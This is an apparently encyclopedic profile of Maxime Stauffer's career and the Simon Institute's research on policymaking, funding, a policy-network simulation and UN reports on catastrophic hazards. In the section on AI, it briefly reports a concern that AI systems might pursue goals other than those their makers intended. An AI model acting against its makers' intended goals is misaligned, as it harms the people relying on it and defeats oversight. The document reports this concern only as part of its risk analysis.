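# Maxime Stauffer: Career and Work at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance

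## Studies and early policy work in Geneva, 2014–2020

Maxime (Max) Stauffer is a policy researcher in Geneva. In 2021 he and Konrad Seifert founded the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank that they lead together. His name comes up most often in discussions of artificial intelligence at the United Nations. The institute now focuses on what Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* calls "frontier AI diplomacy". It researches how states might jointly govern the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and teaches diplomats and civil servants about those systems. His earlier work dealt with how governments and international organisations make decisions and whether outsiders can help them decide better, and little of it concerned AI.

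That work grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Many of its members are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Some hold the stronger view that an action's value depends mainly on its effects in the very distant future. Longtermists give special weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an irreversible worldwide collapse of society, because such an event would kill people now alive and also deprive all later generations of their future.

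Geneva suits people who want to bring these concerns to governments because it houses a large part of the United Nations system and diplomats from nearly every country work there. When Seifert and Stauffer announced their institute in March 2021, they wrote that more people attend policy events in Geneva each year than live in the city, which has a population of 300,000. They had both lived there since 2014.

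### Studies and Effective Altruism Geneva

The two men met in 2014 as students of international relations. According to his profile on Manifund, a website where charitable projects look for funding, Stauffer studied the subject at the University of Geneva and also studied computational mathematics at Johns Hopkins University. The profile doesn't mention a degree from Johns Hopkins. The founders wrote in 2021 that he "complemented" his bachelor's degree by studying complexity science, which examines systems, such as markets or traffic, whose overall behaviour arises from many parts acting on one another. By 2018 he had written an introduction to the field for social scientists.

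Seifert gave up his studies in 2016 to turn the pair's student project into a professional organisation. According to the European Leadership Network's profile *Konrad Seifert*, he co-founded Effective Altruism Switzerland and built it up to an annual budget of about half a million Swiss francs.

The student project was Effective Altruism Geneva, which Stauffer and Seifert founded in 2015 with Stauffer as co-president. It offered training, contacts and career support to people who wanted to apply the movement's ideas. Online Info .ch's *Association Effective Altruism Geneva* gives its registered purpose as promoting altruism based on scientific fact and reason through education, research and community-building, without political or religious ties. The group was more interested in policy than this purpose suggests. Its page on the web forum LessWrong, *Effective Altruism Geneva*, lists working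 groups on policy strategy and AI safety, and an ambition to do professional policy research on existential risk in Europe. From about 2018 Stauffer and Seifert led a working group on understanding and improving policymaking, and most of their later work at the Simon Institute began there.

### Between researchers and officials

In 2018 Stauffer also co-founded the Social Complexity Lab in Geneva. The lab aimed to do quantitative research with government agencies and international organisations, showing how individual behaviour and social interaction produce results that nobody planned. His writing from this period includes a 2020 piece for the lab on what complexity science can offer policymakers, and a review of how scholars have used it to study armed conflict, published as a book chapter in 2021.

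Stauffer also held two shorter roles in these years, although the founders' account does not date them. He did forecasting research at the Graduate Institute of International and Development Studies, a postgraduate school in Geneva. He also advised the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, on evidence-based policymaking.

His main job was at the Geneva Science-Policy Interface. According to the University of Geneva's *Geneva Science-Policy Interface*, the university launched this body in October 2018, with support from the Swiss foreign ministry, to strengthen cooperation between scientists and the international organisations in the city. As a broker, it gives joint projects small grants, introductions and advice through an annual call, and it also trains scientists and officials, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva Science-Policy Interface*. In one such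 project from 2020–2021, ETH Zurich, a technical university, and the secretariat of three treaties on chemicals and waste built an online platform where the secretariat could tell scientists what evidence it needed.

Stauffer was a science policy officer there in mid-2020. Later profiles list him as a senior science-policy officer, presumably after a promotion. He stayed on when he started the institute, and the programme for ACUNS's 2022 conference session *Connecting Science and Policy to Tackle Global Challenges* lists him under both organisations.

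Stauffer also studied the brokering itself. His slides, *The Empirical Reality of Science-Policy Collaborations*, began from an earlier finding that collaboration between researchers and policymakers is the factor most often reported as helping research get into policy. He then asked what such collaborations look like in Geneva, what they try to achieve and what counts as success. He drew on a dataset of 156 entries gathered through desk research and two crowdsourced sets of 40 and 24. He also wrote for a wider readership. He and a co-author named Gallagher produced two pieces on evidence-based policy in 2019 and 2020, one of them about power and politics. On his own, he wrote about brokering knowledge and about using computer simulations to design policy.

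### The 2019 grant

In March 2019, the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects meant to strengthen the effective altruism movement, awarded $18,000 for research by Stauffer and his colleague Jan Pieter Snoeij at Effective Altruism Geneva. The funder's report, EA Funds' *March 2019* (2019), gives 8 March as the payout date. The round distributed $512,000 among ten recipients.

The money paid for research on prioritisation in policymaking and for a research agenda on improving policymaking. Scholars have proposed many models for ranking policy problems and options, and the research was meant to work out which model suits which circumstances. The agenda was to cover the existing evidence and the open questions. The fund's managers knew of no thorough, systematic account of the subject, and hoped the agenda would inform research, career choices and the allocation of funds. They expected two people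 to work on the project full-time, one of whom would also take a contract at the Geneva Science-Policy Interface to test the agenda's hypotheses in practice. That person is not named in the report, but Stauffer was publishing with the Interface that same year.

The grant is a limited endorsement. The five managers (Ding, Foster and colleagues, 2019) called it speculative and justified it largely by what they might learn from it. They based their confidence in the team on their own experience and on feedback from others. They reposted the report on the Effective Altruism Forum after the Centre for Effective Altruism had completed its due diligence and approved the awards. Because the funder and recipient belonged to the same movement, the award does not indicate interest from policymakers.

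### "How to guard the guardians themselves"

In mid-2020, Stauffer presented preliminary results from this research, by then a joint effort with Seifert, at EAGxVirtual 2020, an online conference for the effective altruism community. *Applications are open for EAGxVirtual 2020* gives the conference's opening date as Friday 12 June. A transcript of the talk appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2021, which explains why some listings carry the later date. The talk condensed one chapter of a planned book on longtermism in policymaking, which later became a series of working papers.

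In *How to guard the guardians themselves*, Stauffer preferred to see policymaking as a social network, in which policies emerge from people dealing with one another, rather than as a black box, a set of formal procedures, a cycle of stages or a series of reactions to change. He wanted to know how to help policy teams, the small groups within this network that have to make sense of a problem and design a response, make decisions.

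Stauffer wanted to improve how policy teams select information and turn it into decisions. In his view, lack of information is not their main difficulty. Policy teams decide collectively and in a hurry. They are unsure of the facts and often of the values at stake, and they find out slowly, if at all, whether a decision worked, so they fall back on heuristics, or mental shortcuts. A large literature explains how to supply policymakers with better evidence and predictions, but another accurate report will not necessarily improve the decisions of a team that already has more material than it can absorb.

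He and Seifert found no review that compared ways of doing this, so they carried out their own. They searched the literature and interviewed 30 technical officers, diplomats and policymakers. This produced twelve strategies, which they cut to four:

- Multi-criteria decision analysis is a formal procedure for choosing among options. A group defines its problem, agrees on criteria, lists the options and rates each option against each criterion. Cost-benefit analysis is a simple relative with only two criteria.
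- Serious games are simulations with an educational purpose. The review looked at those played in person, in which decision-makers try out choices and see the consequences at once.
- Nudging means small changes to the way a choice is presented.
- Diversity in teams means mixing people of different backgrounds, seniority or ethnicity.

The pair identified 194 references and reviewed 111, spread roughly equally across the four strategies. They scored each strategy on its likely impact and the strength of the evidence. Impact depended on whether the strategy promotes things that help groups decide well, such as participation, cohesion and a clear process, and whether it suits political conditions such as uncertainty and time pressure. The scores were yes or no because the literature did not support finer distinctions. Evidence strength depended on the number, quality and consistency of the studies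 and how closely their settings resembled politics. All four strategies scored "medium" on evidence, for quite different reasons.

| Strategy | Quality of the studies | Consistency of results | Studied in political settings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-criteria decision analysis | Much lower than for nudging | Good | Yes | Promising |
| Serious games | Weak | Acceptable | Yes | Promising |
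| Nudging | High | Poor | No | Not promising |
| Diversity in teams | Low | Very poor | Very rarely | Not promising |

The best experiments were on nudging, but they concerned passwords, food and energy use, and none dealt with political decisions. Studies of diversity came mostly from companies, used different definitions of the term, and found benefits mainly for innovation.

The ranking is weaker than the verdicts make it appear. The evidence scores are level, so the ranking depends mostly on the impact scores. Several of the qualities that earn a high impact score (facilitation, participation, a clear process) come close to describing a structured procedure or a facilitated game, so the scoring favored the two winners from the start. The case against nudging is mainly that nobody had tried it on policymakers, which is a good reason not to recommend it yet but does not show that it would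 fail.

Stauffer acknowledged much of this, calling most of the underlying references low to mediocre in quality and naming six limits of the review. The most serious is that it measured things thought to lead to good decisions rather than the decisions themselves, so he could not say whether multi-criteria analysis leads anyone to help more people. The method of comparison was new and needed improvement. The four strategies are a tiny sample of those one could try, and they overlap, since a serious game can include the other three. He also conceded that they bear only loosely on how people process information, the problem he had set out to solve, and that teaching officials a new technique gives them yet more information to process.

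The questions afterwards brought out a further weakness in his favoured method, multi-criteria decision analysis. It is a family of more than 60 methods, which can give different answers from the same material. A method that adds up weighted scores lets an option's strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another, while a method that sets a minimum for every criterion would reject the same option. Choosing a method is therefore also a judgement, and it is easy to overlook in a procedure that Stauffer values mainly for making judgements explicit.

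Stauffer thought a quick form of the analysis might suit civil servants and technical officers, but not necessarily politicians. In his view, politicians interpret the same issue differently, so sharing information and agreeing on how to frame the issue would help them more. Asked whether to educate decision-makers or the public, he chose decision-makers, citing what he called "small bits of evidence" that working with officials succeeds more often than public campaigns.

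The question with the most votes was how to make governments care about policies that outlast their time in office. Stauffer pointed to more than 60 proposed mechanisms for representing future generations, including an ombudsman and different voting systems, and admitted that nobody knew which work best. Such reform would take a long time. Meanwhile, he favoured using existing opportunities, such as negotiations that admit outside experts, and mentioned plans to run a serious game on biological risks at the World Economic Forum and then at the United Nations.

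It was also unclear whether policymakers wanted this kind of help. Stauffer's interviewees had called better decision processes "the elephant in the room" because everyone knew they mattered but no one had time to work on them. When he pitched training to UN staff, they asked for evidence that it worked, and they took an interest when he explained that multi-criteria analysis had been used for decades. Some diplomats dismissed the idea, telling him that policymaking is too complex to control and that it is more sensible to give up on process and network instead. Stauffer found this a bit cynical, but he had himself begun by describing policymaking as a social network. If policies do emerge from people dealing with one another, the diplomats' advice deserves a fuller answer than he gave.

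## Founding the Simon Institute and modelling how policy changes, 2021–2022

Despite the diplomats' advice to forget about process and network instead, Stauffer and Seifert announced the Simon Institute on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 March 2021, in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*. They named it after Herbert Simon (1916–2001), the social scientist who formalised "bounded rationality", the idea that people make decisions with limited mental capacity. Simon also did early work on complex systems and artificial intelligence.

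The founders reasoned that to flourish in the long term, civilisation has to reduce global catastrophic risks, meaning disasters that would do severe harm worldwide and overwhelm the capacity to respond. They saw policymaking as the natural tool because it is the most influential way in which people deliberately coordinate. In their view, it needed four improvements to serve the long term: public narratives that include future generations, institutions that take their interests into account, agendas that cover unlikely disasters, and better decisions. The institute chose to work on decision-making and expected progress there to build the capacity for the other three.

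That last step is doubtful, because officials can reason well about the aims their governments set and still give future generations no weight. The founders wanted decisions to be "more anchored in ethics", but they did not explain how a training course would change a government's aims.

### Why Geneva, and why quietly

The founders favoured working with international bodies partly because protection from global catastrophe benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, arise between countries, and others, such as pandemics, need a coordinated response. They also thought the field was neglected, because existing longtermist policy organisations worked on national policy in the United States and Britain, and only marginally on the EU. They argued that national security concerns constrain national policy work, while international organisations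 offer neutral ground and access to nearly every government at once.

Neglect can also mean that others have looked and found little to gain. A reader whom the institute addressed as Nuño pressed this point a year later in a comment on the founders' review of their first year. He doubted that the UN matters much, noting that the New START nuclear treaty came about outside it and that the Biological Weapons Convention has a tiny budget. The institute thanked him but did not answer in detail. In the review, the founders had left a full justification of working with the UN for a later post.

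Geneva offered potential funding as well as access to diplomats. The founders said that local foundations held $17 billion, most of it tied to the area and almost inaccessible to anyone based elsewhere. The pair had also built up contacts in the city over seven years.

They put "longterm" in the name to help establish long-term governance as a field, to find allies and to keep the organisation from drifting away from its values. They thought a focus on the distant future would seem unusual to officials without putting them off, because officials already accepted concern for future generations, as in the UN's sustainability agenda. The website, which they wrote for policymakers, was open about this philosophy, but they kept effective altruism, the movement behind it, out of the branding. They cited risks to reputation, politicisation and conflict with the movement's other activities.

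They began with training out of the same caution. They wrote that consensus in policymaking emerges gradually through argument, and that working closely with officials would show them what officials need. Public attention can shift an agenda, but it can also backfire on an organisation too small to handle the reaction. They planned no advocacy campaigns or policy recommendations of their own for the foreseeable future. They would run their training within the projects of established partners: the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, where Stauffer still worked, the UN's training institute and the Swiss mission.

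### Michael Aird's questions

Michael Aird, who had commented on a draft, asked about this choice in the discussion under the announcement. Seifert often wrote "we" in his replies, but the views below are his.

Aird pointed out that the post seemed to offer only two options, public campaigning or building up the organisation, when an institute could also research what to recommend or privately make specific recommendations to the few officials who matter. Private advocacy might work especially well on cheap, technical policies that the public ignores. Seifert agreed and said that targeted advocacy was part of what he meant by building capacity, because it reveals allies and allows small tests. For now, the institute would keep its message general, saying that the long-term future matters more than governments allow for and that they neglect catastrophic threats.

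Aird also asked whether some problems might be too urgent for a slow approach, though he did not think so himself. Seifert replied that haste was risky while longtermists had no fully worked-out policies ready for adoption. He also thought a newcomer could not act urgently, because established actors first wait to see whether it lasts. He expected most of the institute's impact to come 5 to 20 years later.

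Seifert had said that trusted insiders can create "windows of opportunity", the moments when change becomes possible, instead of waiting for them. Aird suggested that outsiders can create them too, citing climate campaigns and the civil rights movement. Seifert answered that public advocacy creates "windows of implementation" instead. Under pressure, policymakers want to be seen to act, and they do whatever looks best at that moment. He argued that pressure therefore helps only if someone has already worked out a good proposal. He made an exception for a group with a single chance to be heard, which might as well campaign and hope for roughly the right result.

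To support working from the inside, Seifert cited mostly American research in which an advocacy campaign's success correlates with the advocate's connections and knowledge of institutions, but not with the campaign's budget. He added that the comparison between insiders and outsiders deserved more scrutiny. The research does not settle that comparison, because success also brings connections, and a finding about what makes advocates effective does not show that a protest movement would have achieved less. Aird, who already leaned towards Seifert's view, called the evidence a small update in its favour.

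Seifert's useful distinction raises a problem for the institute. If public pressure is wasted without finished proposals, someone has to write them, and the founders had decided not to. They relied on other organisations for proposals, but a year later they still described robust policy ideas as lacking, especially at the international level.

Seifert had argued, correctly, that international civil servants have no voters to mobilise. Aird's final point was that voters matter even in Geneva, because diplomats answer to governments, which answer to voters.

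### The 24-month test

The founders gave themselves until mid-March 2023 to grow and to show first signs of impact. Their governing board would then decide whether they had succeeded. It had six members:

- Ralph Hertwig, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development who studied how people decide
- Nicolas Seidler, director of the Geneva Science-Policy Interface
- Catherine Rhodes, executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge
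- Martina Kunz, a research fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence
- Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, a decision researcher at the University of Southampton
- Igor Linkov, a science and technology manager at the US Army Corps of Engineers

Seifert said the board had full power to close the institute. According to him, Hertwig described the board's task as finding out whether the founders were "visionary, entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases". The members were well qualified to judge this, but two of them were not independent. Seidler ran the organisation where Stauffer had his other job, and Linkov later led one of the institute's projects.

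The announcement listed five results that surveys and case studies should show within 18 months of work. Aaron Gertler, a forum reader, admired the commitment but found some of the results fuzzy. Seifert agreed and said the institute had no baselines yet and would use its first pilots to set them. The first-year review, from spring 2022, allows an interim comparison with the five results.

| Criterion | Position after one year |
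|---|---|
| Policymakers use insights and tools from the training | A pandemic exercise existed but proved hard to run: diplomats had little time, and many would have needed security clearance |
| Policymakers better understand global catastrophic risks and longtermism | Two international organisations expressed interest in learning more |
| Longtermists better understand international policymaking | A workshop brought together about 30 researchers and officials, and Oxford biosecurity researchers met senior diplomats at a dinner |
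| Individuals improve their career plans | About 33 people had advice calls |
| The institute's research passes peer review | One journal accepted a paper and two rejected others |

The results with policymakers were thin partly because COVID-19 forced some events online and cut others short. Even so, longtermist researchers benefited most clearly from the first year. The founders' best figure is for the dinner, which cost between $6,000 and $7,000 including staff time. A longtermist grantmaker reported that it would have been worth about $50,000, but the grantmaker was valuing access to diplomats, and it is harder to tell what the diplomats gained. The founders called their estimates of impact educated guesses. They had also learned that many policy actors understood the distribution of risks even less than expected.

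One of the rejected papers was the comparison of four decision-making strategies that Stauffer had presented in 2020. *Government Information Quarterly* turned it down.

Stauffer worked at most 60% of full time for the institute in this period. The University of Geneva paid his salary, and the two jobs together came to about 140% of full time. Only Seifert worked for the institute full-time.

The founders do not appear to have published a verdict from the board. The institute continued past its deadline. It held workshops in January and September 2023, according to Digital Watch, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, later recommended $1,461,194 for it over two years. By then it had narrowed its focus to AI. The board evidently let the institute continue, but could have done so even if it had not met all five criteria.

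### Early money

At launch, both founders had funding until the end of 2021. They asked for at least $113,000, enough for roughly one full-time post until the end of 2022. They said they could use up to about $2 million, which would pay for about seven posts for two years.

They raised far less at first. They submitted six proposals to EA Funds, the effective altruism movement's grantmaking body, requesting about $600,000 in total, and received $46,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund rejected an application without comment. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found the institute promising but its track record too short.

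According to the founders, funders refused because they worried that a young organisation with public ambitions might do harm in policy circles, and that an institute would be harder to shut down than a project by two individuals. EA Funds paid for a minimal version to see how it did, and the founders agreed not to pursue other grants above 100,000 Swiss francs until March 2022. They covered part of the shortfall with about 68,000 francs from private donors, an agreement for 50,000 from the Swiss government for the project under Linkov, and one for 30,000 through the Geneva Science-Policy Interface. The government agreement is important despite its size because it came from outside the movement.

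The institute received larger grants in 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) lists $381,000 in general support from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn in the first half of that year. The fund's procedure favours projects that excite at least one of its advisers, so the grant does not imply that they all agreed. By July 2022 the institute had also received $820,000 from the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to the EA Forum's entry on the institute. The two grants totalled about $1.2 million, nearly twice the $650,000 that the founders had named as the minimum for both of them to work full-time for two years, but well short of the $4.3 million they wanted for a team.

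FTX collapsed that November. Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund's leadership resigned, expecting the fund to be unable to honour many of its grants. The forum entry suggests that the institute had already received its money, but it is unclear whether it later had to return any.

### Institutional fit

*Policymaking for the Long-term Future*, the first of the working papers that replaced the founders' planned book, came out in draft in April 2021. It introduces the concept of "long-term institutional fit" as a way to find where policymaking institutions most need improvement, and recommends better spatial, temporal, functional and representational fit.

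An institution fits a problem when its reach matches the problem's. A national health agency is a poor spatial fit for a global pandemic, and a government with a four-year term is a poor temporal fit for nuclear waste. Functional fit would mean having the right powers and abilities, and representational fit would mean giving a voice to the people affected, including those not yet born.

The framework helps sort complaints about institutions, but its dimensions can conflict. A body that covers the whole world may match the geographic scope of a global risk while leaving most of the people it affects with little say. The founders discussed the practical implications with the Swiss government and reported encouraging reactions from academics and practitioners. The journal *Futures* rejected the paper, and the founders were reworking it in spring 2022.

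### A model of how policy changes

*A Computational Turn in Policy Process Studies* (Stauffer, Mengesha and colleagues, 2022), the paper that did pass peer review, appeared in the journal *Complexity* in April 2022 after major revisions. It simulates how people in a policy network come to agree. Stauffer, the first author, reviewed the literature, and he and Isaak Mengesha designed the model and wrote the paper. Mengesha programmed the model and analysed the results. Igor Krawczuk had programmed an earlier version, and he, Seifert, Jens Fischer and Giovanna Di Marzo Serugendo commented on the work.

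The paper starts from the observation that most changes in public budgets are small, while a few very large ones account for most of the money that moves. Researchers have found this pattern in both democracies and autocracies, but have had trouble explaining how it arises from what individual officials and lobbyists do. Stauffer's review covers 41 works that treat policymaking as a complex system. Only 15 involve formal models, and most of those have little connection to the established theories of policymaking. The new model was meant to close this gap by turning assumptions common to four such theories into rules that a computer can follow.

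The simulated people, or agents, each hold an opinion on a single issue, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. They start in a network where a few agents have many links and most have few. Some act more often than others. When an agent's turn comes, it can do one of three things:

- It can try to become more central by linking to a contact of a contact, preferably a well-placed one.
- It can gather support by adjusting its links so that most of its contacts agree with it, while a few do not.
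- It can try to persuade a contact to move towards its own opinion, provided that their opinions are already close.

The chance of success rises with the agent's political capital, which Stauffer and colleagues define as a product of three factors:

PC = α × β × c

Here α is the agent's ability, between 0 and 1. The factor β measures support and equals 12x(1 − x)², where x is the average distance between the agent's opinion and those of its contacts. This bell-like curve peaks when x is one third. The factor c measures centrality, meaning how often the agent lies on the shortest path between others. The model ranks all agents by centrality, with r running from near 0 for the most central to 1 for the least, and sets c to 3e^(−3r), which falls steeply as r increases.

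For example, two agents might have equal ability (α = 0.5) and the best opinion distance, one third, which gives β ≈ 1.78. If one is near the centre of the network, at rank 0.1, it has c ≈ 2.22 and political capital of about 1.98. If the other is near the edge, at rank 0.9, it has c ≈ 0.20 and capital of about 0.18. Position alone gives the central agent eleven times as much political capital. Because the factors multiply, a very low value on one keeps capital low even when the others are high. An agent whose contacts all share its exact opinion has x = 0, so β = 0 and it has no capital, however able or central it is.

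In the simulation, agents form coalitions with others who hold similar opinions. A small number move between coalitions and often hold central positions for long periods. Political capital becomes very unevenly distributed, and a few agents account for most of the sudden jumps in it. The paper interprets this as a sign that influential people seize opportunities more than they dominate constantly.

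Opinion shifted suddenly across the whole network only when the authors added an outside event, such as a crisis that draws attention to the issue. Starting at step 1,000 of about 2,000, they made every agent act at every step and doubled the opinion distance across which agents can persuade each other, from 0.1 to 0.2. They restored the old settings after 200 steps. The event broke up the stable coalitions or sped up their convergence, and the network eventually reached a consensus.

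Nobody fitted this model to data, and the paper describes it as "not empirically validated" and some of its settings as "somewhat arbitrary". Such a model can still show what follows from a set of assumptions. Its most informative result is that adaptive agents in a network produced only stability, when the authors had expected that they might also produce sudden change. This shows that the model's assumptions are not enough to produce sudden change. It does not prove that real policy needs a crisis to change quickly, since a model with different rules might behave differently.

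The other results depend more on how the model was built. Its formula rewards agents who are central and who keep some contacts they disagree with, and capital then helps those agents improve their position further, so it is not very surprising that well-placed go-betweens do best. Similarly, the outside event makes agents open to more distant opinions, which almost guarantees more agreement. Real crises sometimes drive people apart, but the model has no mechanism for that, a limitation noted in the paper.

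The paper's model assumes that being well placed when an opportunity comes is valuable, so its results are not evidence of that value, even if they seem at first to favour the institute's strategy of patiently building contacts and positioning itself for such opportunities. The outside event in the model could represent a protest movement as easily as a pandemic. If it represents a protest movement, outsiders would break the deadlock, much as Aird had suggested. The model also does not measure whether a policy is good, and its agents gain as much from spreading a bad idea as a good one. The agents cannot learn to reason better, so the model cannot show whether training officials works.

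## Reports on global catastrophes and the turn to AI, 2022–2023

In 2022 the institute began to raise existential risk within an existing UN process, the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction. UN member states adopted this agreement in Sendai, Japan, in 2015. Its goal is to prevent new disaster risks and reduce existing ones, according to a UN report reprinted for a student conference in WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025). The framework expires in 2030, as do the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

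Halfway through this period, the UN reviewed what states had achieved. It published its findings in January 2023, and governments met to discuss them in May. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–19 May 2023* (2023), delegates called for better governance, investment in resilience and a focus on prevention.

The review suited the institute because the framework covers more than floods and earthquakes. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), which supports the framework, considers technological hazards and existential risk within its scope, so nobody had to negotiate a new mandate before raising them. The timing was also good, because UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for work to define and identify existential risks better in his report *Our Common Agenda* (2021). In *Update on the Simon Institute*, a review of their first year, the founders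 described 2021 as a breakthrough in policymakers' responsiveness to longtermist concerns.

The institute spoke at the May 2023 meeting and at the Global Platform on Disaster Risk Reduction, a UN conference, according to Digital Watch. Other people working on existential risk were also advising UNDRR, so the institute can take only part of the credit for the office's interest.

### The thematic study

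The institute's main contribution to the review was a 61-page study, UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023). UNDRR's page for the study names no author, but Digital Watch credits the institute and calls the study the first UN report on the subject. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a report from later that year, cites the study as the work of "Stauffer, Maxime, and others". Stauffer was therefore probably its lead author, though the citation does not show which parts he wrote.

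The study focuses on AI and biotechnology. Its central claim is that technology is making a worst-case global disaster more likely. New technologies can bring enormous benefits, but they usually have unintended effects, often cause accidents and sometimes fall into the wrong hands. In the past, the risks were often small compared with the benefits. According to UNDRR's summary, this is no longer so, and governance is struggling to keep up with the pace of change.

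Faster change may explain why regulators fall behind, but it does not establish the summary's claim that the risks of new technology now rival its benefits. The danger is also not entirely new, since nuclear weapons have threatened the whole world for more than 75 years.

The study's main proposal is "risk-informed development", which means considering risks when deciding what to build and fund, instead of dealing with the damage later. According to Digital Watch, it also describes possible ways to govern AI.

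### What counts as a global catastrophe

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* is the more substantial work to carry Stauffer's name. Stauffer and colleagues published it on 14 September 2023. He was the first of seven authors, who came from five organisations:

- Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert, Simon Institute
- Jenty Kirsch-Wood, UNDRR
- Anne-Sophie Stevance, International Science Council, a worldwide body of scientific organisations
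- Lara Mani and Lalitha Sundaram, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, University of Cambridge
- Sarah Dryhurst, University College London

The report discloses that the institute paid for the literature review and survey behind it. The other organisations provided some outside scrutiny, but the institute had an interest in finding that its subject deserved more attention. The Cambridge centre's executive director had also joined the institute's board in 2021, so the centre was not fully independent.

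The authors observe that researchers often classify catastrophes by how they end, for example in extinction or collapse. They wanted to understand how a disaster grows, so they borrowed three terms from disaster research. A hazard is a process, event or activity that may cause harm. Exposure means the people and property in its way, and vulnerability means the conditions that make them easier to harm. In a large volcanic eruption, the gas is a hazard, the farms under the darkened sky are exposed, and a shortage of stored grain makes people vulnerable.

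They define a global catastrophic risk as an event that could cause a widespread disaster that governments and the private sector together could not control. Such an event could kill at least 10% of the world's population or alter humanity's course, but humanity could recover from it, unlike from an existential catastrophe.

With about 8 billion people alive, the threshold is about 800 million deaths. The authors estimate that COVID-19 killed 6 to 20 million people, and say that a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times larger. That is true for the low end of their estimate, but at the high end the threshold is only about 40 times the COVID-19 death toll.

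The paper acknowledges that 10% is arbitrary and mentions a proposal to use 25% together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. It also reports criticism that the definition sets no time limit and overlooks wider damage to societies and ecosystems. The alternative condition, altering humanity's course, is also not quantified, so the 10% threshold excludes less than it seems to.

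### Choosing ten hazards

The authors started from UNDRR and the International Science Council's catalogue of 302 hazards, ranging from floods and infectious diseases to pesticides and cyberattacks. They reviewed publications that explicitly discuss global catastrophic or existential risk, then surveyed experts from groups linked to UNDRR about which of the 302 hazards could escalate and how. They used 254 responses. Experts challenged the approach and commented on the results in two online consultations, held in September 2022, before the survey, and in March 2023, after it.

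For each hazard, the authors calculated agreement as the share of people answering about it who said it could escalate. All 26 people who answered about international armed conflict said yes (100%). Flash floods received 38 yes answers and 39 no answers (49%). The authors excluded hazards with fewer than five answers and selected the ten with the highest agreement.

| Hazard | How it might escalate |
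|---|---|
| Volcanic gases and aerosols | Particles block sunlight, cool the planet and reduce harvests |
| Deadly pandemics | A natural or engineered disease overwhelms health systems |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Treatments stop working, so outbreaks are harder to contain |
| Harmful algal blooms | Toxins and loss of oxygen damage fisheries and food supplies |
| Nuclear agents and nuclear winter | Smoke blocks sunlight, and up to 5 billion people could starve |
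| Radiation agents | Fallout or an accident contaminates large areas for a long time |
| Infrastructure disruption | Failures in communications or power spread to services that need them |
| Hazards of the Internet of things | Attacks through connected devices disrupt hospitals, banks or energy |
| International armed conflict | A war draws in more countries and could turn nuclear |
| Environmental degradation from conflict | Damaged land and weakened government prolong instability |

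The report misleadingly calls these the "10 most reported" hazards. Thirty-eight respondents said that flash floods could escalate, while 26 said so of armed conflict. The method favours hazards that few respondents disputed over hazards that worried many of them.

It also does not account for the number of answers. If the respondents were a random sample of experts, 26 yes answers out of 26 would show with 95% confidence that at least 89% of experts agree, while five out of five would show only that at least 55% do. Both count as full agreement. Counts are published only for armed conflict and flash floods, so readers cannot tell whether any of the other nine choices is based on just a few people's answers.

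Only 26 of the 254 responses covered armed conflict and 77 covered flash floods, so most respondents apparently rated only part of the catalogue, presumably the part they knew. If so, another problem is that the ranking compares the views of different specialists, who may not have meant the same thing by "escalate".

This may explain some odd choices. The authors argue that algal blooms could become "a major environmental crisis", but that is far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity. They give asteroid impact as an example of an event that could directly cause extinction, and the catalogue includes near-Earth objects, but asteroids are not on the list. The survey seems to have measured whether a hazard can grow, and many hazards can grow without approaching the report's threshold.

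The case for nuclear winter, pandemics and large eruptions is stronger because it also draws on separate research. The authors give a 1 in 6 chance per century of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more, but the chance of an eruption causing a global catastrophe must be lower. Tambora in Indonesia erupted at about that size in 1815 and killed far less than a tenth of humanity.

The authors say the list is neither ranked nor exhaustive. They meant it mainly as a basis for working out what dangerous hazards have in common.

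### How AI entered the report

AI could not have been one of the ten because the catalogue did not appear to include it. Survey respondents pointed out that AI and climate change were missing. The report suggests that they were left out because each combines many hazards or is still emerging. It adds both as processes that can create or worsen other hazards.

They do not say how many respondents mentioned AI, and the survey did not include AI in the vote that flash floods failed. They cite the institute's thematic study for the claim that AI is also an existential risk in itself, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other.

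They make a better case that AI could amplify other dangers. As a general-purpose technology, it affects many sectors at once, while the ability to audit and regulate it lags behind. Someone could use it to design a deadlier pathogen. Governments that rely on it could escalate a political crisis by mistake or miss the start of an outbreak. AI systems might also fail to follow their makers' intended goals because the makers expressed them imperfectly. The report adds that AI could have global effects before it becomes superhuman. These routes to disaster are plausible, but the report does not estimate how likely each is.

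### Shared traits and recommendations

The paper identifies ten traits common to hazards with escalation potential. Such hazards grow exponentially, reach the whole world and cause damage that cascades from one system to another. They change societies irreversibly, overwhelm the capacity to respond, and erode trust and cooperation. They are uncertain and complex, and governments have to share responsibility for them. Many are new and have technological origins.

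The report links each trait to a weakness in governance and illustrates it with a past event. Exponential growth exposes poor preparation, as in the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, which the World Health Organization and the affected countries were slow to recognise. Technological origins expose governance that moves more slowly than technology, as in 2011, when two research groups made H5N1 bird flu more transmissible among mammals and set off a debate about how to govern such research. This approach resembles "long-term institutional fit", the idea from the founders' 2021 working paper that an institution's reach should match that of its problem.

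The traits would be more useful if the rejected hazards had been checked for them too. Without that comparison, nobody can tell which traits make a hazard dangerous. At least two, global reach and overwhelming the capacity to respond, largely repeat the definition of a global catastrophe. Others do not fit every case. A volcano, for example, has no technological origin, and the report attributes one to only some of the hazards. By the report's own account, none of its historical examples was a global catastrophe.

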